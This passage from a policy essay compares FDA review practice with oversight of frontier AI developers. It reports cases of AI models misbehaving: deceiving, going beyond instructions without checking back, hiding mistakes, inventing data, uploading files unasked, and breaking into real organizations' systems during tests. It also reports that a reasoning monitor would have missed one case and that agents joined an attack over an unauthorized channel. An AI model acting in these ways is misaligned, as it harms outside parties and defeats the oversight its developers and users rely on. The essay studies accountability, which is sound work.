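| | FDA reviewer who dissents | Anthropic's internal team | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | The FDA | Anthropic | Anthropic |
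| What the reviewer saw | The sponsor's full application | The same information as the report's writers | The unredacted report, some internal evidence and answers to questions |
| Who could change the review | Nobody, once it was final | Anthropic made a redacted version | Anthropic could check it before publication, but changed nothing |
| Who had to answer it | The official who made the decision | Nobody | Nobody |

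Anthropic could check METR's review before publication because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood that the check was meant to catch confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. That is reassuring about this review, but METR relied on an informal understanding for protection that FDA reviewers have by law.

### The reviews of 2026

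METR's next reviews are a better record of how its criticism changed a report. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revision METR received on 3 March. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ. METR again saw the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

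In May, METR did the same for the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that Claude models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR based its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) partly on nonpublic evidence and tried to mark where its conclusions drew on that evidence, which readers can't check for themselves.

METR's reviews come close to a recorded dissent. In 2025 METR criticized several of Anthropic's arguments but still agreed that the risk was low, so its criticism didn't amount to opposing a release. Because METR is an outside organization, its reviews also don't show whether anyone inside Anthropic had made the same objections.

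METR has gained some independence over what it publishes. Earlier agreements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies had no right to approve the report. METR adds that the project behind the report was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Anthropic has continued to involve reviewers in deciding what to redact. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it said it would show the redacted text to its internal team and some external reviewers, and ask both groups whether the redactions were appropriate.

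The company still largely decides who reviews its reports. One alternative is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, notes that the trust can request an external review but had not done so, and recommends that it request one next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would have less reason to worry about whether the company would invite it back.

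Other critics publish reviews without being invited. MCNAIR, for example, posted a review of Anthropic's biology assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 and called for independent risk assessments. Such reviews are worth searching for because developers have no duty to link to them.

### Why whistleblower protection is no substitute

SB 53 protects some employees who report problems, which is different from putting a dissent on file. It covers employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also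 give them a way to report anonymously inside the company.

Most scientific disagreements don't amount to a danger or a violation. Suppose a biologist thinks that a model's test results put it above a company's threshold, and the managers disagree. The managers may have followed the safety framework exactly, and the biologist may not be sure that the model is dangerous. The FDA would routinely include that opinion in the file. In California, the biologist would have to decide whether it was serious enough to report as a danger or a violation.

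Even when the law protects an employee's report, the developer doesn't have to publish the employee's argument or its own reply. The Attorney General's annual reports, due to begin in 2027, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

METR's 2025 review shows that there can be substantial disagreement even when no whistleblower has come forward. Anthropic told METR that it had received no internal reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risk, yet METR and the company's own stress-testing team both disputed parts of the sabotage report. FDA staff have, and need, both whistleblower protection and the right to put a dissent on file.

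### Would publishing dissent make staff more guarded?

A developer could object that employees will write less honestly if they know the public will read their comments. A reviewer might leave out a tentative worry, or managers might move difficult discussions from documents to phone calls. Publishing dissent also creates a legal risk, because anyone who sues the developer could quote it.

The FDA's experience gives this objection some support. The eteplirsen team member asked the board for anonymity. According to Borio, the team member also said that at least two reviewers had left or were leaving the FDA after the decision process and outside pressure, and that members of the public had sent the staff abusive messages. Publishing reviewers' names can make such pressure worse.

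But the reviewers who stayed silent about Woodcock's draft said they did so because they thought she had already made up her mind. The board also feared that her early involvement had discouraged debate, and didn't blame publication. A company that publishes nothing could have the same problem if its chief executive announced a release date before the safety staff had finished their work.

By 2011 the law required the FDA to publish its review packages for new drugs, and reviewers still recorded disagreements in about a quarter of the packages that MacGregor and colleagues studied. This shows that staff can write frank objections even when they expect the public to read them, though nobody knows how many more they would have recorded in private.

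Unger's own career also supports this. Citeline's *FDA’s Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent* reports that he criticized the eteplirsen approval on a public panel while still in his post. He later objected to approving a similar Sarepta drug, according to Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. In Pink Sheet's *Sarepta’s Aftermath*, FDA leaders say that staff had largely put the dispute behind them, although leaders have an obvious reason to say so.

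Unger was a senior official, and the board said he was heard partly because of his perseverance and confidence. A junior researcher at an AI company may have neither his standing nor the job security of a government employee. That is a good reason to let reviewers withhold their names and to keep early drafts private, but a weak reason to withhold the final objection, because a developer could publish it with the reviewer's job title instead of a name, alongside its own reply.

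## Looking for open expert hearings

The FDA publishes its reviewers' objections only after it has decided on a drug. But an advisory committee meets before the decision, and its outside experts question both the sponsor and the FDA's staff in public.

### How a meeting works

The FDA had 34 standing advisory committees in 2023, 18 of them for human drugs (Daval and Kesselheim, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*, 2023). Most members are doctors, researchers or statisticians, and a few represent consumers or patients.

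1. FDA staff set the agenda and write the questions. Some ask directly whether the agency should approve the drug, and others ask about a single trial. The FDA announces the meeting at least two weeks ahead.

2. The FDA and the sponsor each prepare a briefing document. Members get the documents two to three weeks before the meeting, and the public gets them at least 48 hours before.

3. Members disclose financial interests linked to the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. As GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains, the FDA can exclude a member who has a conflict of interest or grant a waiver. It must publish the reasons for a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

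4. The sponsor and the FDA present their evidence, and members question both.

5. Members of the public who signed up in advance speak for about an hour in total.

6. The committee discusses the FDA's questions and usually votes. Everyone votes at the same moment, electronically, and members then explain their votes.

7. The FDA posts the transcript within 90 days, along with the slides and minutes.

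The transcript is more informative than the vote because a yes-or-no vote can hide a lot of doubt. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* reports a search of 14 years of transcripts for members who said they had struggled to choose.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the FDA to publish the documents that an advisory committee uses. In 2007, Congress added section 355(s) of Title 21 (the text is on the government website govinfo), which covers drugs with a new active moiety and biological products with a new active ingredient. Before approving one of these products, the FDA must either refer it to an advisory committee or summarize its reasons for not doing so in the action letter, which tells the sponsor the decision.

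The law doesn't define which reasons are acceptable. An older FDA regulation lists priorities for referral, such as significant safety hazards and major scientific controversy, but leaves the choice to the commissioner. To find out why a new drug had no hearing, readers can start with its approval letter, though the explanation may be brief.

### The MDMA meeting

On 4 June 2024 the FDA consulted its committee on psychiatric drugs about MDMA (ecstasy), which Lykos Therapeutics wanted to sell for use with psychotherapy in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. In two late-stage trials, patients who took MDMA had improved more than patients who had the same therapy with a placebo.

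The FDA's briefing document had already described two serious weaknesses in the trials, both of which a review memo can explain well. Most patients could tell whether they had taken MDMA, so their expectations may have caused part of the improvement. The trials also hadn't systematically recorded effects such as euphoria, and the FDA needed that data to judge the risk of abuse.

The hearing added testimony from outside the trial data. Some public speakers alleged that people running the trials had encouraged patients to report good results and play down bad ones. If that was true, harms were missing from the records, and reanalyzing the data could not have revealed them. Committee members also asked how much of the improvement came from the therapy, and how to ensure that therapists outside a trial delivered it the same way.

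The committee voted 9–2 that the data did not show the treatment was effective, and 10–1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. In August the FDA declined to approve it and asked for another trial.

A drawback of public testimony is that nobody at the meeting could verify the allegations. Supporters of the drug also complained that the committee knew too little about psychedelics. But the worries about conduct had some basis. Soon after the FDA's decision, *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers on earlier MDMA studies because of unethical conduct at a trial site.

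The hearing also produced briefing documents and a transcript, which are probably the fullest public account of the case against MDMA. The FDA did not have to publish a review package because it turned the drug down.

### How often the FDA asks, and whether it follows the advice

Daval's research group published two studies of the years 2010 to 2021, one of which covers the 482 new drugs that the FDA approved in that period. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that committees had reviewed 114 of them, or 24% ("adcomm" is trade shorthand for an advisory committee or its meeting). Public Citizen gives the yearly shares as 55% in 2010, 59% in 2011, 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021. Press accounts give different starting figures because some begin in 2010 and others in 2011. The number of reviewed drugs fell from 17 in 2011 to three in 2021.

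The FDA's use of committees had fallen before. Daval and Kesselheim cite an earlier finding that committees met on 52% of the new drugs approved in 1999, but only 24% of those approved between 2000 and mid-2006. The share was higher after Congress passed the 2007 law, but it later fell even though the law required the FDA to give reasons for not consulting a committee.

The other study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), examined 409 meetings, including those on drugs that the FDA rejected. The number of meetings per year fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. The pandemic may explain some of the drop, but the FDA could hold meetings online, which made them easier to arrange.

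The study also compared the committees' votes with what the FDA did.

| Vote on a new drug | FDA had acted accordingly one year later | FDA had acted accordingly by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes because later votes on the same drugs replaced them. The 67% figure makes the FDA look more willing to overrule its advisers than it was. The median delay between a negative vote and approval was 700 days, long enough for new evidence to appear, but the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to review that evidence. The 20 drugs the FDA approved despite a negative vote include eteplirsen and aducanumab.

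The FDA's actions matched 88% of the committees' votes when votes on safety and other matters are also counted. This agreement doesn't show how much the committees influenced the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, predicted what it would do anyway, or sat on a committee that the FDA had organized to favor the result it wanted.

There is some evidence that hearings improve decisions. Daval and Kesselheim cite a study of drugs approved from 1986 to 2009, in which drugs reviewed by a committee with few or no conflicts of interest had fewer safety problems once on sale. But the FDA chooses which drugs to send to a committee, so the drugs may have differed in other ways.

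### The decline and the restart

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency "would like to get away" from committee meetings on individual drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he thought the meetings were a lot of work for the company and the agency, and were redundant now that the FDA had begun publishing its complete response letters.

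Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, while the agency holds a hearing to get advice before it decides. His argument is convincing. The program for publishing the letters also appeared to have stopped by November 2026, which strengthens his argument because the proposed substitute for hearings was no longer reliable.

Tidmarsh seemed to retract the remarks and resigned in November 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The article cites an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which counted seven meetings in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against three of the seven votes, or 43%, up from 16% between 2020 and 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a change of policy, because three or more disagreements would happen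 about 9% of the time even if the true rate were still 16%.

Meanwhile, the FDA had started holding what it called expert panels. The first two, in the summer of 2025, discussed hormone therapy for menopause and antidepressant use in pregnancy. Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, reports how Daval and Kesselheim compare the two formats.

| | Advisory committee | Expert panel |
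|---|---|---|
| Membership | Continuing | For a single event |
| Conflicts of interest | FDA checks before the meeting | No check before the meeting |
| Questions from the FDA | Yes | No |
| What members do | Discuss the questions and vote | Give short individual talks |

Daval and Kesselheim argue that these panels may break the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advance notice and published documents when an agency seeks advice from an outside group. The FDA's defense depends on whether the panelists advise as a group. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the act applies to people who give advice collectively, and the FDA says on its web page about the panels that "individual experts may offer their recommendations". FDA officials also told GAO that the act does not cover the panels.

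The FDA therefore has an arguable case, but a panel of this kind is still a poor substitute for a committee. The menopause panel did not deliberate or answer any question from the FDA, yet Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the agency's decision to remove the strongest warnings from hormone therapies was "based on" it. A court may never rule on the panels. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, thinks it unlikely that any group has enough to gain from suing.

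The FDA resumed committee meetings on drugs on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap, starting with two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* quotes consultants who doubted that the change would last. Makary then left, and BioCentury's *Upcoming FDA adcomms will test post-Makary independence* (2026) described the agency as returning to a more conventional approach. In June a committee voted unanimously for Moderna's flu vaccine, which the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

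A July 2026 meeting on deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients, shows what was lost when the FDA canceled earlier hearings. The FDA had canceled a hearing on the therapy planned for July 2025 and rejected the therapy that month. At the 2026 meeting, the two sides disagreed about whether the main trial had succeeded. Capricor said the therapy had met its main goals, while the FDA wrote in its briefing documents that it had missed the outcomes fixed in advance (Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*). The committee voted 9–3 that Capricor had not shown substantial evidence of effectiveness, according to Fidler (2026), in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*. The next day it voted 10–3 for Replimune's melanoma treatment, which the FDA had rejected twice.

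In September the FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its process and began recruiting new members nationwide. The official position has reversed within a year, and it could change again. By 1 December the FDA had another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and some analysts expected it to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

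### Looking for an AI equivalent

The FDA has come closest to holding a public expert hearing on generative AI. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2024 to discuss how the agency should assess medical devices that use generative AI, before and after they go on sale. In November 2025 the committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA described a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression and asked the committee what evidence its maker should have to provide.

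These meetings had independent experts, published materials and public comments. But the committee advised on a type of product, so no developer had to defend a particular model. It also advises only on medical devices, which excludes most uses of a frontier model.

Legislators do question developers in public hearings. In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the company's head, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, testified beside him. Both answered the senators' questions, but Marcus had no right to cross-examine Altman about GPT-4's test results. A hearing like this can put a promise on the record, but senators with a few minutes each for questions are unlikely to find a flaw in an evaluation.

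The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel whose members would suit an open hearing because they are experts independent of AI developers. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office can then investigate. But the act doesn't require the panel to question a developer in public, and the Model Report may arrive too late for the panel to discuss it before the model is released.

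| Forum | Do experts ask the questions? | In public? | About one model? | Before its release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Health Advisory Committee | Yes | Yes | No | No particular release at issue |
| Senate hearing of May 2023 | No, senators do | Yes | No, about AI in general | No |
| EU scientific panel | It advises the AI Office, which can question developers | No public session required | Possibly | Not normally |

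None of the three has experts question a developer in public about one model before its release. Some of this questioning happens in private, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, but the public got METR's conclusions rather than a transcript. When a system card mentions consulting outside experts, it's worth checking whether the developer has published the experts' questions and its own answers.

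### Speed, secrecy and independent experts

A developer could object that hearings are too slow, because a model reviewed on the FDA's timetable could be out of date before its release. The FDA's median time from a favorable vote to approval was 74 days, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

But the hearing itself takes only a day or two of that time, after about two weeks' notice. The notice period could run while outside evaluators finish their tests, and the hearing could follow directly. Preparation would still take time, which was Tidmarsh's complaint about drug hearings. It would make sense to hold hearings only when a model raises a new kind of risk, as GPT-6 Astra did in cybersecurity.

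The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to open hearings in AI than in medicine. A public discussion of how a model helped design a pathogen could be dangerous, and developers have trade secrets to protect. The FDA removes confidential material from its briefing documents and can close a meeting in exceptional cases. Daval and colleagues couldn't classify two of the 409 meetings they studied because the FDA had closed them to the public.

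An AI hearing would probably need closed sessions more often, but many of the important questions are safe to discuss openly. OpenAI shouldn't describe the software flaws Astra found until they are fixed. It could still tell a committee how much its experts steered the model, and how many systems a model must break into before the company considers it Critical.

Independent experts may be the hardest to find, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for developers or hope to work for them. The FDA has similar trouble. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* reports that the committee that reviewed Capricor's therapy in July 2026 had only four standing members, and the agency had to bring in temporary ones.

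Some members of an AI committee could be specialists in other fields. A virologist can judge whether a biology test resembles real laboratory work, a hospital's security chief can judge whether a simulated network resembles a real one, and a statistician can ask how many times the developer ran the test.

The FDA's records suggest that a committee can screen strictly for conflicts of interest and still keep most of its members. For 17 meetings of the committees that discuss opioids, the agency invited an average of about 29 members per meeting and excluded a member only 15 times in total. GAO criticizes the FDA for not publishing how it decides these cases, more than 13 years after Congress required guidance on financial conflicts. An AI committee could avoid that mistake by publishing its conflict rules before choosing its members.

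Those rules should distinguish between kinds of financial ties. Daval and Kesselheim cite a study of FDA committees from 1997 to 2011 in which members with financial ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote for its product. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. If the same holds in AI, a researcher who has advised several developers might be allowed to vote, but one whose only client is the developer under review should not be.

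## Checking what is withheld, refused or corrected

The FDA removes confidential material from the documents it publishes, and AI developers and government institutes also omit material from theirs. A reader can't recover the missing text but can often find out what kind of material it was, why it is missing and who has read it. A reader can also look for models that a developer tested and then held back, and for claims that the developer later found to be wrong.

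### Redactions

The FDA's redactions mostly protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as how a sponsor makes its drug. Under FOIA the agency has to show where it deleted something and which exemption it relied on. It marks trade secrets and commercial information "(b)(4)" and deletions for personal privacy "(b)(6)". Half a page of (b)(4) is routine in a manufacturing review, but the same gap in a discussion of deaths during a trial would deserve a closer look. A reader who thinks the FDA cut too much can file a FOIA request for the passage, then appeal and finally sue.

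SB 53 lets a developer redact what it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why. It must also keep the redacted material for five years, as Glassman notes in a guide for companies.

These rules cover the documents that developers have to publish, which are the transparency report and, for large developers, the safety framework. They don't cover incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use, which go to the state in confidence.

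SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer can also leave out an awkward result by writing a shorter summary, which, unlike a redaction, leaves no mark on the page. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns companies that too much redaction could make their disclosures less effective. That warning may push some companies toward vague summaries, which attract less attention than heavily redacted pages.

Signatories of the EU code can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from the summaries they publish, and the code doesn't require them to mark where they removed text. But the AI Office has the full Model Report. In California, readers get better notice of redactions, but the state doesn't routinely get the full text.

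| Document | Must it show that something is missing? | Who has the full text? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Yes, with the legal reason | The FDA |
| California transparency report | Yes, for redactions, as far as secrecy allows | The developer, for at least five years |
| Public summary under the EU code | No | The developer and the AI Office |
| Parts of a system card that no law requires | Probably not | The developer |

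Publishing the full details of an AI evaluation could also help someone cause harm, which is seldom a reason for secrecy in drug reviews. A competitor who learned how a sponsor purifies an antibody might copy the product, but would be unlikely to hurt anyone with that knowledge. A full account of a model's hacking tests could include a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and one of its biology tests could explain the hardest steps in growing a virus. A developer should withhold such details even if it would gain by publishing them.

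Developers can also cite the risk of misuse to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. Separating methods from results helps here, because the exact prompt that got past a filter is useful to an attacker, while the share of prompts that got past it is much less useful. A developer may need to delay publishing even that figure until it has repaired the filter, but should be able to publish it afterwards. If a report withholds both the method and the results of a dangerous-capability test, the reader should expect a specific explanation, or a statement from an outside evaluator who has seen both.

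METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is a good example of how to mark redactions. OpenAI had the right to remove any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

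OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, though METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR therefore paraphrased some excerpts and put the paraphrases in curly braces. It also notes in the text where OpenAI removed figures to protect its intellectual property.

The statement on the first page is useful because METR knew what OpenAI had removed, but it depends on METR's opinion of what was important. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A developer could add a similar statement to a system card if it let an outside evaluator read the unredacted version.

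### The publication of FDA rejections

Until 2025, the FDA didn't usually publish a complete response letter unless it later approved the drug, so the public learned about most rejections from the companies themselves. According to the FDA, a 2015 analysis by its own researchers found that companies' announcements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, companies failed to disclose the request about 40% of the time.

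The 40% figure is more serious. A company that mentions the main problem but leaves out several minor ones adds to the 85% without misleading anyone much. But an investor or patient who doesn't know that the FDA wants another trial may expect the drug years too early.

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into one database. This was less of a change than it seemed, because all the letters concerned products that the agency had since approved. Most of them were already in the approval packages, as Eglovitch (2025) points out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*.

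The FDA took the more important step on 4 September 2025, when it released 89 unpublished complete response letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters* adds that letters on withdrawn or abandoned applications would come out in batches. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the database held 458 records by 13 August 2026.

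Readers can search the letters or download them from FDA's *Complete Response Letters* page, which has separate files for approved and unapproved applications. The agency redacts each letter individually, so it may black out a subject in one letter and leave it visible in another.

The letters let outsiders check what a company says about a rejection. The law firm Debevoise warns in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors may compare a company's announcement with the FDA's stated reasons and cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit. The letters also have a scientific benefit, because other companies can avoid repeating a mistake. In *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, Craven (2026) quotes an expert who calls failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge".

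But a letter is much less informative than a review package. It lists the deficiencies that prevented approval, so readers don't see the full case for the drug or the memos from any reviewers who wanted to approve it. If the statisticians and the medical officers disagreed, the letter gives only the agency's final position.

The program also has a weak legal basis, since the 2007 law on review packages doesn't cover rejections. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that one attorney thought prompt release might violate the agency's own disclosure rules. *Engaging With FDA's New Complete Response Letter Policy* (Rodel, Rubin and Runsten, 2026) says that a citizen petition, a formal request to the agency, drew new attention to the practice when it was filed in April 2026. By November the program appeared to have stopped. A missing letter in late 2026 therefore doesn't show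 that the FDA approved the drug or is still reviewing it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The nearest thing to a public rejection of a frontier model is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the delay in statements to the press. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

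Other news reports give more detail. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and one about reporting what it had done.

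A reader therefore knows roughly which tests went badly, but the news reports don't give the scores, how much worse the model was, how many times OpenAI ran the tests or what result would have been good enough. They also differ on what OpenAI decided. Beaumont describes a delay, while Ray writes that OpenAI would not release the model. A complete response letter would normally settle both points, because it states the FDA's decision and usually recommends what the sponsor should do about each deficiency.

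None of these stories cites a published test report for GPT-6.1 Astra. The most obvious place to look for its scores is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out seven weeks later and has a section titled "Blocker Deception" and a change log. The October addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model.

OpenAI probably didn't owe the public any report at all, because it had not released the model.

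This gap also affects how much a later model's success proves. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If a developer tests five unsafe versions and the errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.9⁵). A reader who sees only the passing version's card would think the test was much stricter than it was. The same problem arises if the developer trains each new version to do better on the test the last one failed, because the model may learn to pass without becoming safer in other situations. The news reports do not show that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the card for any model that replaces a rejected one should explain what changed.

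Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Holding back a nearly finished product is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can affect a release. It doesn't show that the company would do the same if a competitor were about to overtake it.

A duty to publish every rejection could backfire, because developers might describe failed models as unfinished experiments to avoid reporting them. Drug sponsors can't do this once they have applied, because the FDA writes the rejection letter. For AI, the duty could begin when a developer has set a release date or told customers about a model. That would exclude ordinary research versions, but would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had announced it.

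### Corrections after approval or release

The FDA expects to learn more about a drug once many people take it. Sponsors have 15 days to report a side effect that is serious and unexpected, and the FDA publishes adverse-event reports in a database, without patients' names. The agency can require a sponsor to run further studies or to add new safety information to the label. Old labels and letters stay on Drugs@FDA with their dates, so anyone can see that the agency approved Balversa for one group of patients in 2019 and a narrower group in 2024.

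The system has well-known weaknesses. Doctors and patients don't report every side effect, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem. Follow-up studies can also end early, as Biogen's last trial of aducanumab did. Still, a reader knows where to look for problems with an approved drug.

Bad news about a released AI model is more scattered. OpenAI keeps change logs in its system cards, and six days after release it used the GPT-6 Astra log to qualify the model's alignment results. But SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to revise a transparency report when new evidence contradicts it. The EU code requires signatories to update a Model Report when the report's reasoning weakens, though the update and its changelog go to the AI Office.

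Incident reports have a similar problem. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Assembly analysis. This is the same deadline as for a drug's side effects. The law firm Fisher Phillips says developers have only 24 hours if harm is imminent. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after unauthorized access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers therefore often don't have to report a near miss. The public will get only annual, anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

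OpenAI introduced its own, broader procedure in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case of model misbehavior. The safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs, which determines the deadline for telling the public. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if the teams overrule them.

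| Reporting rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for sponsors | A serious and unexpected side effect | 15 days | Yes, without patients' names |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Only in anonymized annual summaries |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days | Not normally |
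| OpenAI's voluntary procedure | Misbehavior that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | Yes |

OpenAI's procedure covers the kind of event that California's law often misses. The six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day included models that hid mistakes, invented missing data and uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. Apparently no one was injured, but a reader of a system card would want to know about such incidents when judging a model's honesty. The oldest incident dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the public learned of it.

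The procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it or delay releasing details for legal or security reasons. Readers can check for a newer version in the section on incident response and disclosure in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November.

### Two investigations after the event

Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows why a reader should look for a second report after reading the first. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to work in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 test runs.

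In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the July report and added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first search had missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic noticed them only while collecting material for METR's planned outside review. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored carrying on. The strongest support for this conclusion came from experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the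 target was real. The model's behavior barely changed until that evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. The same caution applies to any system card that quotes a model's reasoning as proof of its intentions.

The September assessment also affects how to interpret the earlier system cards. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in them, but its pre-release audits did not show that the behavior could be this severe. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the later models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It also found that a new monitor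 that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process, with clear criteria, for publishing findings that go beyond its system cards. Until developers link such findings to the original cards, readers have to search for them by the model's name.

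METR's August investigation of OpenAI's agents is more independent, since OpenAI did not write it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They read about 1,300 transcripts, with a lot of help from AI agents that METR says were often unreliable. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits it valued at about $400,000.

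OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more data. This is to OpenAI's credit, but the investigators depended on its willingness to cooperate. The company also set the dates and the seven questions they could examine. It did not ask them to check its own report on the attack, its planned fixes, earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to its systems.

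The METR report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about whether OpenAI fixed the cause. METR later argued for fuller investigations, which according to The Decoder would examine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned changes would solve the problem. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this, since it runs for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

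## Writing an FDA-style review memo for an AI model

An FDA summary review puts the decision, the evidence and the disagreements in one document. No AI report does this yet. Several proposals for outside approval or auditing of frontier models help show which parts of an FDA review would apply to AI models.

### Proposals for approval and auditing

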